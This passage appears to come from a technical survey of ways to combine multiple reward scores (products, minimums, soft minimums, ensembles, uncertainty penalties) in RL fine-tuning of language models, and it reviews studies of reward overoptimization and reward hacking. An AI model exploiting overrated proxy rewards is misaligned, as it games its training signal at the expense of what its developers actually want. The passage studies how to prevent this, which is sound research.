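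| Logarithm of the product | 1.1, 1.1, 10 | 82% |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 1 | 100% |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 82% |

In the bottom row, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 are the values of σ(zᵢ), and the weights apply to the raw scores.

The gradients of the product and its logarithm point in the same direction but differ in size. If all three scores are 0.1, the product gives each score a weight of 0.01, while the logarithm gives each a weight of 10. The product therefore gives its weakest training signal when all of a response's scores are low.

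The log-sigmoid weight can never exceed 1, which limits how far one very low score can crowd out the others. If the lowest score falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its weight under the logarithm of the product rises from 10 to 100, and its share rises to 98%. Under the log-sigmoid rule, its weight rises only from 0.9 to 0.99, and its share is 83%. Both rules add up logarithms of probabilities, but their weights differ because the log-sigmoid weight applies to the raw score, which has to move a long way to change a probability that is already close to zero.

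### Policy gradients use only the reward's value

The usual methods for training language models never compute these derivatives. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains, estimate the gradient of the average reward directly from sampled responses. Ignoring refinements such as clipping, the estimate is the average of

advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the response.

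Training differentiates the model's log-probabilities, and the reward enters only as a number inside the advantage. The reward therefore doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from a pass-or-fail program, and a minimum is no harder to use than a sum.

The concentration on low scores comes back through the differences among sampled responses. Suppose GRPO compares a response scoring (0.99, 0.9, 0.1) with one scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.14). The first response is 0.09 higher on the first score, and the second is 0.04 higher on the third. The first has the higher sum, 1.99 to 1.94, but the second has the higher product, 0.113 to 0.089, and the higher minimum. When the responses in a group differ only slightly, the gap in combined reward between any two is roughly the sum of the gaps in each score, each multiplied by that score's gradient weight.

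If the scores vary independently and by similar small amounts, each score's contribution to the variance of the combined reward is proportional to the square of its weight. Under the product, the lowest of the three scores accounts for about 98% of the variance among responses, and the other two for about 1% each. The lowest score therefore has more influence than the 82% in the table suggests.

A sum isn't neutral either. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that when GRPO adds up several scores, the correlation between one score and the resulting advantage is, in a large group,

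(σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σσᵢ),

where σᵢ is that score's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other scores. For two uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first score.

A score's influence therefore depends on its weight times its spread. In a product, it depends on the score's spread divided by its typical value, so a score around 0.9 that varies by 0.27 has about the same influence as a score around 0.1 that varies by 0.03.

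If the weakest score is 0.1 for every response in the group, the product reward is 0.1 times the product of the other scores. GRPO's normalization cancels this constant factor, so training proceeds on the other scores. If the other scores are all higher than 0.1, the minimum gives every response the same reward of 0.1, which provides no training signal. The product can therefore still train the model on other qualities when it cannot yet improve its weakest one, while the minimum cannot.

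### When the weakest score is also the noisiest

Concentrating on one score means relying on its accuracy. Suppose three scores measure the same quantity, and their estimated gradients have the same expected value but independent noise with variances of 1, 1 and 9. Let the noisiest belong to the lowest score, with the scores at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 as before. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the noise in the combined gradient is:

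| Weighting | Weights | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance | 0.47, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Product | 0.09, 0.09, 0.82 | 6.0 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 1 | 9 |

The product would need about five times as many samples as equal weights, and about thirteen times as many as inverse-variance weights, to match their noise levels. More samples help only if the noise is independent across samples. If a reward model consistently misjudges one kind of response, a larger batch won't average out the error.

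Taking the minimum adds its own problem, because noise partly determines which score is lowest. If three proxies would give a response the same score without errors, and their errors are normal with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3, the noisiest proxy sets the minimum 43% of the time, compared with 33% if all three were equally noisy. This share approaches one half as the proxy's noise grows, because its error is positive half the time, and a large positive error puts it above the others. The minimum therefore discards the noisy proxy's large overestimates but keeps its large underestimates.

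In GRPO, one such underestimate can distort the advantages of a whole group. Suppose four of eight responses get a reward of 1 and four get 0, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Then an error lowers one of the zeros to −5. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3, one at least this negative occurs about 5% of the time. The group's mean falls to −0.125 and its standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 1.9. The good responses now get +0.59, the three other bad ones get +0.07, and the mismeasured response gets −2.6. Training slightly reinforces three bad responses, and the largest advantage in magnitude comes from an error. Scores between 0 and 1 can't distort the advantages this much, which is another reason to bound scores before combining them.

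Giving noisy scores less weight would help, but a score's spread within a group reflects both noise and real differences in quality, and researchers treat that spread in contradictory ways. Ichihara and colleagues standardize each score separately before adding, which gives the scores equal influence if they are uncorrelated. They tested this on a toy problem with 50 possible actions and three scores that tracked the same underlying value, with noise standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. With the plain sum, GRPO improved the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all, and separate standardization found a better policy faster. Even so, equal influence is far too much for the noisiest score in this problem, which inverse-variance weighting would nearly ignore.

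Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, instead treat a wide spread of scores as evidence of a strong learning signal and weight each standardized score in proportion to its standard deviation. Multiplying by the standard deviation undoes the standardization, so responses keep the order they have under the ordinary weighted sum. Only the size of the updates changes, and it shrinks when the scores conflict.

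Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that scores responses along several dimensions, and they track each dimension's share of the total variance. If one dimension's share grows during training, they take this as a sign that the policy is exploiting it and reduce its weight. Scoring the same response several times can show how much of the spread is random noise, but it won't reveal errors that repeat each time.

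### When the weakest score deserves the attention

The noise calculation assumed that all three scores measure one quantity. If they are instead accurate probabilities that a response meets three independent requirements, the chance of meeting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. Raising the lowest probability to 0.2 doubles this chance to 16.2%, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 increases it only to 9%.

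The product's weights are then exactly right, because its gradient is the gradient of the true reward. If the qualities are equally easy to improve and each requires a separate change to the model, a small step with equal weights achieves only 70% of the gain from an equally long step with the product's weights. Inverse-variance weights would do worse than equal weights if the failing quality were also the noisiest, because they would give it almost no weight. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise in a correctly weighted gradient but doesn't correct the direction of a wrongly weighted one.

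Two training methods offer some evidence for focusing on whatever is weakest. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) still sum the rewards but regularly adjust their weights. A reward gets more weight if its average lags behind the others, if it varies a lot relative to its average, or if it has stopped improving. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for correctness, format and length. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% with fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training. Part of this gain came from sacrificing format compliance, which was 70% instead of 94%. With an older 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy improved much less, to 18.6% from 15.9%.

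Giving extra weight to unstable rewards is the opposite of inverse-variance weighting. It was reasonable here because the correctness reward compared the final answer with a known one, so a low score usually meant a wrong answer. With a noisy reward model, the same rule could put the most weight on the least reliable score.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) apply the minimum to the steps of a solution. They train a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step separately. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. In one of their examples, the opening steps only laid out a plan and scored well, while the later steps contained mistakes. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving the problem.

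Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, every step up to the worst one gets credit equal to the lowest score, and later steps get none. In the same example, this made all the steps less likely, especially the first wrong one. Training with the sum collapsed at the start, while training with the minimum performed about as well as training on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps. The lowest score was informative because a single wrong step can ruin a solution. However, a response with fewer steps has fewer chances to get a low score, and the failures they list include responses that shrank to a single step or to none.

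### All-or-nothing rewards and uninformative groups

The main danger of a conjunctive reward is that no response earns it. Suppose a response meets each of four independent criteria with probability 0.3. It meets all four with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A group of eight responses then has only a 6% chance of containing at least one that meets all four, compared with 94% for a single criterion.

In the other 94% of groups under the conjunctive reward, all eight responses score zero. Every advantage is then zero and, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) explains, so is the gradient from the reward. Increasing the group size helps slowly. A group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, contains a full success 41% of the time, and reaching 94% would take a group of about 350.

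The independence assumption often overstates this sparsity. Responses that meet one criterion tend to meet the others, and if the same responses met all four, the conjunctive reward would be no sparser than a single criterion. A rare success also has a strong effect, since one success among eight responses gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4.

The summed reward almost always differs among responses, but it can favor the wrong one. A response that meets two easy criteria earns more than one that meets only the single hard criterion. GRPO's normalization also discards information from the sum. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, where the better response gets the same advantage whether it leads by one pass or by two.

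Products of continuous scores rarely tie exactly, but they can still be sparse in the sense that every product in a group is close to zero. If every response has four scores near 0.3, all the products are near 0.008. GRPO divides the small differences between them by a similarly small standard deviation, so the update is as large as in any other group, even if the differences are mostly noise.

### When undervaluing a response helps

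Partial credit seems the obvious remedy for sparse rewards. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that it can also slow learning. They analyse which responses gain probability under policy-gradient training. In the simplest case, where the model treats every response as unrelated to the others, a response's logit, the number the model converts into its probability, rises at the rate

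probability of the response × its advantage.

A common response with a decent reward can therefore grow much faster than a rare response with an excellent one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and the remaining 79% is spread over many poor responses with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantage is 1.62 for the best response and 1.42 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response's logit rises at a rate of 0.284 and the best response's at 0.016. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best response becomes less likely at first.

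If a faulty proxy also gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre response's advantage becomes slightly negative, and only the best response gains. The error therefore speeds up learning, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough. Their proof covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, but they also find the effect in simulations with sampled gradients.

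They sort errors by their effect on training:

- Undervaluing a mediocre response can help if the model gives it more often than the best one.
- A wrong reward usually does no harm if it stays below the model's initial average reward, unless the response is among the best.
- A wrong reward for a very rare response has little effect over a limited period of training.
- Overvaluing a bad response can do harm even if the best response still scores higher, because the policy can stall on the bad one.

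The protection for very rare responses weakens as training goes on. The proof requires their initial probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training, so it gives little assurance when a developer optimizes a proxy for a long time.

Products and minimums undervalue lopsided responses by design, such as one that is accurate but ignores the requested format. This can help learning if lopsided responses are common and better ones are within reach. But products and minimums harm learning when one noisy proxy gives an excellent response a low score, because the model then becomes less likely to produce such responses. The minimum undervalues both lopsided and excellent responses in these ways, and which error matters more depends on what the model already tends to produce.

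Shang and colleagues compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on prompts with two checkable constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only when the response met both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

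This doesn't always hold. In some of their runs, the all-or-nothing reward failed, while partial credit taught both constraints quickly even though one was much easier. For cases where full successes almost never occur at first, they cite earlier work in which partial credit followed by an all-or-nothing reward beat using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. A theorem in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes how symmetric rules favour an easy reward over a hard one, but it doesn't cover conjunctive rewards because it requires that meeting one condition earns more reward than meeting none.

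The same analysis gives a reason to doubt the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often it ranks a better response above a worse one. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model to stand in for the true reward. They compared ranking accuracy with a version that ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

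### The minimum as a penalty on disagreement

For an ensemble, the minimum works much like an uncertainty penalty. If five scores are independent normal draws with the same mean and standard deviation, their minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The gap is 0.56 standard deviations for two scores, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Adding members therefore increases the penalty, even if the new members are as good as the old ones.

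*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) used this relation to explain results on simulated robots. The system learned from a fixed record of past actions, using several networks to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. Taking the minimum of the networks' estimates lowered the value of random actions much more than the value of recorded actions, because their estimates varied more for unfamiliar actions. In the paper's first tests, increasing the number of networks beat the previous best method by a large margin.

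However, one task needed 500 networks. An and colleagues traced this to networks whose estimates rose and fell together as the action changed, which left little disagreement to penalize in some directions. Training the networks to differ cut the number needed by up to 90%.

The minimum and an explicit penalty can give different results for the same scores. Suppose four members of an ensemble give a response 1 and the fifth gives it 0. The minimum is 0, and the explicit penalty, calculated as the mean minus 1.16 standard deviations, gives 0.34. If only one member gives 1 and the other four give 0, the minimum is still 0, but the explicit penalty gives −0.26. Unlike the minimum, the explicit penalty depends on how many members gave each score, but in the second case its result is lower than any member's score.

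### Soft minimums

A soft minimum gives the lowest score the most weight without ignoring the others. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from a game against an adversary. The adversary shifts belief towards the lower scores but pays a cost, measured in KL divergence, for moving away from the original beliefs. The resulting reward is

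−β log(average of exp(−sᵢ/β)).

A large β makes the adversary's changes expensive, and the result approaches the mean. As β approaches 0, it becomes the minimum. The gradient weight on each score is proportional to exp(−sᵢ/β). For the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, with the gradient noise variances of 1, 1 and 9 used earlier, the compromise looks like this:

| β | Lowest score's weight | Noise variance |
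|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean) | 33% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 53% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 8.4 |
| Near 0 (minimum) | 100% | 9.0 |

A moderate β keeps much of the pressure on the weakest score, with much less noise than the minimum. Cheng and colleagues use the same exponential weights, with a temperature in place of β, to implement their minimum. *C-MORAL* (2026), a system for designing molecules, uses the geometric mean and describes it as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose, since the geometric mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.43, while the minimum is 0.1.

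If beliefs about the reward are normally distributed, the soft minimum equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so it penalizes uncertainty using the variance instead of the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues recommend this variance formula as the default for small ensembles, partly because one very low score can dominate the exponential formula when β is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members. The variance formula also becomes too pessimistic when β is small and the scores aren't normally distributed. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with β = 0.1, it gives −0.08, although the lowest score is 0.1.

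The right β depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten while leaving β at 1 has the same effect on the weights as cutting β to 0.1, which turns a mild weighting toward the lowest score into nearly the minimum. As with the ordinary minimum, a developer also has to align the reward models' zero points first.

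## Simulations with a stand-in for the true reward

How much an aggregation rule helps depends on the size of real reward models' errors and how much those errors differ between models. Researchers can test this with the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues used for single proxies. In this design, a large reward model stands in for the true reward. It labels the proxies' training data and scores the policy during optimization.

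*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger, was the first study to use this design to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models.

### Five proxies that differ only in their random seed

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 example answers, then had it write two responses to each instruction. The gold model scored both. The researchers trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 46,000 of these comparisons. The proxies picked the labelled winner in 60–75% of held-out pairs.

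Human annotators typically agree with each other 60–75% of the time. To imitate their disagreement, Coste and colleagues made a second version of the data in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers did not split the data among the proxies, because proxies trained on less data performed worse. In the noisy version, all five therefore learned from the same wrong labels, and their errors could differ only in how each network fitted those labels.

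The researchers compared three objectives: the mean of the five scores, their minimum, and a variance-penalized score equal to the mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose four members give a response 0 and the fifth gives it 5. The mean is 1, the minimum is 0 and the variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the variance-penalized score is −1. A second response that gets 0.8 from every member scores 0.8 under all three objectives. Both conservative objectives therefore rank the second response higher, while the mean ranks the first higher because of a single member's score.

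The right λ, like β in the soft minimum, depends on the units of the scores, but most reasonable values worked well in these experiments.

### Results under best-of-n and PPO

For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 GPU-hours. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy, and none of the three objectives (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75% (the paper's abstract says 70%). The gold score under the mean eventually fell as n grew, while the minimum and the variance penalty still showed no overoptimization.

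The result with clean labels is limited evidence, because the researchers found it difficult to observe overoptimization in best-of-n without label noise even for single proxies, so an ensemble had little to prevent. The experiment with noisy labels is a better test, but it stops at n = 12,500 and so doesn't show whether performance under the conservative rules would decline at larger n.

Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Over 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest, with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, with a considerable loss in final gold score. With noisy labels, the best final score came at a weight of 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the conservative rules. An ensemble therefore doesn't replace the KL penalty in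 PPO, but a conservative rule lets a developer use a much weaker one.

The same pattern appeared with 35% of the labels flipped. When the researchers extended PPO to 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable. Ensembles also helped at all three proxy sizes, so they add to the benefit of using a larger reward model. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth made little.

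Validation loss, the usual measure of fit on held-out data, did not predict which individual proxies would overoptimize. In one set of five, the proxy with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with better losses did. A developer couldn't have used validation loss to pick the safe proxy, which is a practical reason to use several.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five scores during PPO. With clean labels, it started low and grew almost threefold when the policy optimized the mean, but only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and about 20% under the penalty with λ = 0.1. This fits the explanation that optimizing the mean leads the policy towards responses that some ensemble members overrate. But the low variance under the penalty is partly expected, because that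 objective directly rewards agreement, so the gold score is better evidence that the agreement was useful.

### How much the minimum adds to an ensemble

The gains of 30% and 75% compare ensembles with single proxies, and they include the ensemble that simply takes the mean. They therefore don't measure the value of the minimum. A better measure is how often each final policy's response got a higher gold score than the response from a single-proxy policy, where 50% means no improvement. With noisy labels, the results were:

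| Method and proxy size | Mean | Variance-penalized (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, most of the gain came from using an ensemble, whether by minimum or mean. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the minimum won 58.3% of comparisons against five single proxies, half a point more than the mean. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the five opponents (0.8 points for the minimum and 1.3 for the mean). A win rate measures how often a response is better but not by how much, so the decline in the mean's gold score must have been small or confined to a minority of prompts.

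The evidence for the conservative rules is stronger under PPO than under best-of-n. With the smallest proxies, the mean was barely better than a single proxy, while the minimum won 57.9% of comparisons and the variance penalty 59.0%. These gaps of seven or eight points are about twice the standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points, so they are suggestive but not overwhelming. The rules probably help more under PPO because it can keep making an overrated kind of response more common, whereas best-of-n can only choose from what the original policy writes.

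### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is also a reward model, so its mistakes count as the truth. If it overvalues long answers, a policy that learns to write long answers appears to improve. The sample answers in the paper show that a good gold score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single proxy repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The worst-case policy was less repetitive but put Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the variance-penalized policy put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. The researchers describe the conservative policies' answers as strong, which is fair to their style but not their accuracy.

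The label noise is also unusually benign because it is random. If the gold model always scores one response above another, that response still wins 75% of the comparisons after random flipping, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. The noise shrinks the gap between the two responses but keeps them in the right order, and more data makes that order clearer. If annotators instead consistently favour confident answers, more data reinforces the same mistake in every member of the ensemble. The members may then all give a bad response a high score, as happened with a wordy reply in Eisenstein and colleagues that didn't answer the question.

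Coste and colleagues also did not test a product of rewards, so their experiment provides no direct evidence about multiplication. The natural version to test in this design would be to convert the scores to probabilities and take their geometric mean.

### A pessimistic ensemble without reward models

In 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* carried the minimum over to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats

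β log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting policy)

as the reward of a response and fits these implied rewards to the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can still overoptimize. In the paper's experiments, its win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell substantially. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest did not solve the problem, because it selected a worse version of the model than the best one available.

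The new method, PEPO, divides the preference data into two to four parts and trains one policy on each. Unlike the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles, these policies do not learn from the same wrong labels, but each trains on less data. To generate text, PEPO gives each possible next token a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it. Suppose one policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The first policy's most likely token drops from 0.6 to 0.2 because the second policy gives it a probability of only 0.1.

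The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses from a range of language models. They used a different model, Llama-3-70B, to judge the results on 805 prompts. The judge is another stand-in for the true reward, but at least it did not label the training data. At each method's best epoch, the win rates against the starting model were:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
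|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χ²PO replaces DPO's usual KL penalty with one that punishes large departures from the starting policy more heavily. The last method also trains the model to imitate answers in the dataset. Both come with guarantees that require knowing, at least roughly, which policy wrote the responses in the data. That was not the case here, and the paper says PEPO's advantage narrows when the starting policy wrote them. PEPO's own win rate rose and then levelled off once the ensemble was large enough, which took two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. For the 7-billion-parameter models, adding further members made performance worse because each one had less data.

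None of these baselines is an ensemble, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of the minimum from that of combining several policies. A milder rule may also work better. The researchers tried replacing the minimum probability of a whole response with the mean minus η standard deviations. Their proof requires η = √(n − 1) for n members, or about 1.4 for three, which makes the rule at least as pessimistic as the minimum. In practice η = 0.1 worked better, which is close to a plain average. On the Llama model after one epoch, this version had a higher win rate than the token-by-token minimum, although it was slower.

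The exact minimum over whole responses was too slow to be practical. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that falls as the members disagree more. The acceptance rate fell towards zero during training, and generating and judging one set of answers took about 80 hours on a single GPU, versus about 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version.

PEPO's guarantee covers only a finite table of prompts and responses. It sets the number of ensemble members at 3.5 × log(prompts × responses²/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For one prompt, 20 possible responses and δ = 0.05, that is 32 members. In a simulation of that size, an ensemble of three did best, so the proof doesn't explain why such small ensembles work.

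### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble of full reward models has to stay in memory throughout reinforcement learning, and the same memory could hold one larger and more accurate model. PEPO reduces this cost by giving all its members a shared base model and training only a small set of extra parameters for each. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the ensemble altogether. They use the reward model's last internal representation of a response, a vector e, and estimate the uncertainty of its score as

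b √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the vectors of all the responses in the preference data and b is a constant. The estimate is small when a response resembles the training data and large when it doesn't. Suppose 100 training responses have vectors of length 1 pointing in one direction, and a single response points in a perpendicular direction. With the usual small addition to M that keeps it invertible (here 1 in each direction), the square root is 0.10 for a new response in the common direction and 0.71 for one in the rare direction. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models the formula is a plausible guide and not a guarantee.

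In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply a similar idea to best-of-n. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike those seen in training, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the response's reward. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that uses prediction error as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

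Their true reward is whether the final answer is correct, so this experiment doesn't depend on a gold model's opinion. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 responses per problem. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds). The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

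| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline at large n and also raised the peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. The reward model was so misleading on BigBench-Hard that selecting by its score alone cut accuracy to 1.7%. It is better to drop a score like that than to use it cautiously.

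The penalty seems to work partly by favouring the expected format. In one example, the reward model ranked first, out of 1,000 answers, a wrong one that had a detailed explanation but lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. This is an improvement when a program checks the answer, but it might be smaller on open-ended questions.

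The two ways of measuring uncertainty miss different errors. A penalty on unfamiliar responses can catch a strange response that every member of an ensemble overrates, which disagreement within the ensemble would miss. But the penalty misses familiar kinds of responses that the reward model overrates, and it may reject an excellent answer because it is unusual. The main comparison by Yu and colleagues doesn't include an ensemble, so it doesn't show which method is better.

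### The worst case over whole reward functions

Taking the minimum separately for each response can be more pessimistic than any member of the ensemble. Suppose reward A scores two responses 1 and 0, and reward B scores them 0 and 1. Each response has a minimum of 0, so a policy that gives each response half the time has an average minimum of 0, even though its average is 0.5 under both A and B. An average of 0 would be right only if both responses were bad, but each reward scores one of them 1.

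Zhang and colleagues average the rewards over the policy's responses before looking for the worst reward function. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. They also subtract the average reward of a set of acceptable reference responses, which cancels any constant that a reward function adds to every response. In experiments on dialogue and summarization, they report better results than with PPO or earlier uncertainty penalties.

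Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set of rewards. They assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour. If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 there, the true reward must equal r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some other function that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An imagined adversary chooses that function to make the policy look as bad as possible. The result is

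r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the starting policy that grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. For example, let r = 0.4 and suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.1, the worst-case change in the true reward is a gain of 0.11. If χ² is 2, it is a loss of 0.52. The same gain in the proxy is therefore safer when the policy achieves it with less change in behaviour.

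Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty based on the same divergence. They used four simulated control tasks, such as managing traffic or a patient's insulin, and one language-model task. The language-model task was close to Coste and colleagues' setup, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a small Pythia proxy, but an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The average true rewards, where higher is better, were:

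| Task | Starting policy | ORPO | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method improved on the starting policy in all five tasks, while ORPO made the pandemic policy worse. But ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five. Its penalty had been tuned using the true reward, an advantage no developer would have in practice.

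On the language-model task, the researchers also tried an ensemble of five proxies, which reached a true reward of only 16.12. They conclude that ensembles alone are not enough. Because this ensemble used the mean, the result is not evidence against the minimum or the variance penalty.

The method formally guarantees that the true reward will be at least as high as the worst-case value if the assumed correlation is right. In these experiments the guarantee was too weak to be useful, because the worst-case value on all four control tasks was below zero, the starting policy's level. For traffic it was −268 standard deviations. ORPO's worst case with the same r was far lower, at about −51,000, but either policy could in principle be disastrous. The improvements in the table occurred because the true rewards were much more favorable than the worst case.

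A narrower set of possible rewards makes the worst case more realistic. In a second version of the method, the adversary can only change the weights in a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and acceleration. This version raised the true reward to −675 on the traffic task and −9.9 on the pandemic task. Its advantage in worst-case tests shrank when the true reward included features missing from the sum.

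Both versions also require a developer to choose r without seeing the true reward, and a bad choice can make the policy much worse. On the tomato task, the starting policy earned 5.96. The first version earned 8.24 with r = 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.16 with r = 0.7, so too much pessimism did about as much damage as too little. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value or estimating r from a sample of behaviour with known true rewards.

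## Experiments on human preference data, where reward models share errors

Human annotators can have consistent biases, which the gold-model experiments left out. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and compared the minimum directly with the mean.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights and the sample of text that each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. There were three tasks:

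- **TL;DR:** summarizing Reddit posts, with human preferences between summaries.
- **Helpfulness:** writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation, with human preferences between replies.
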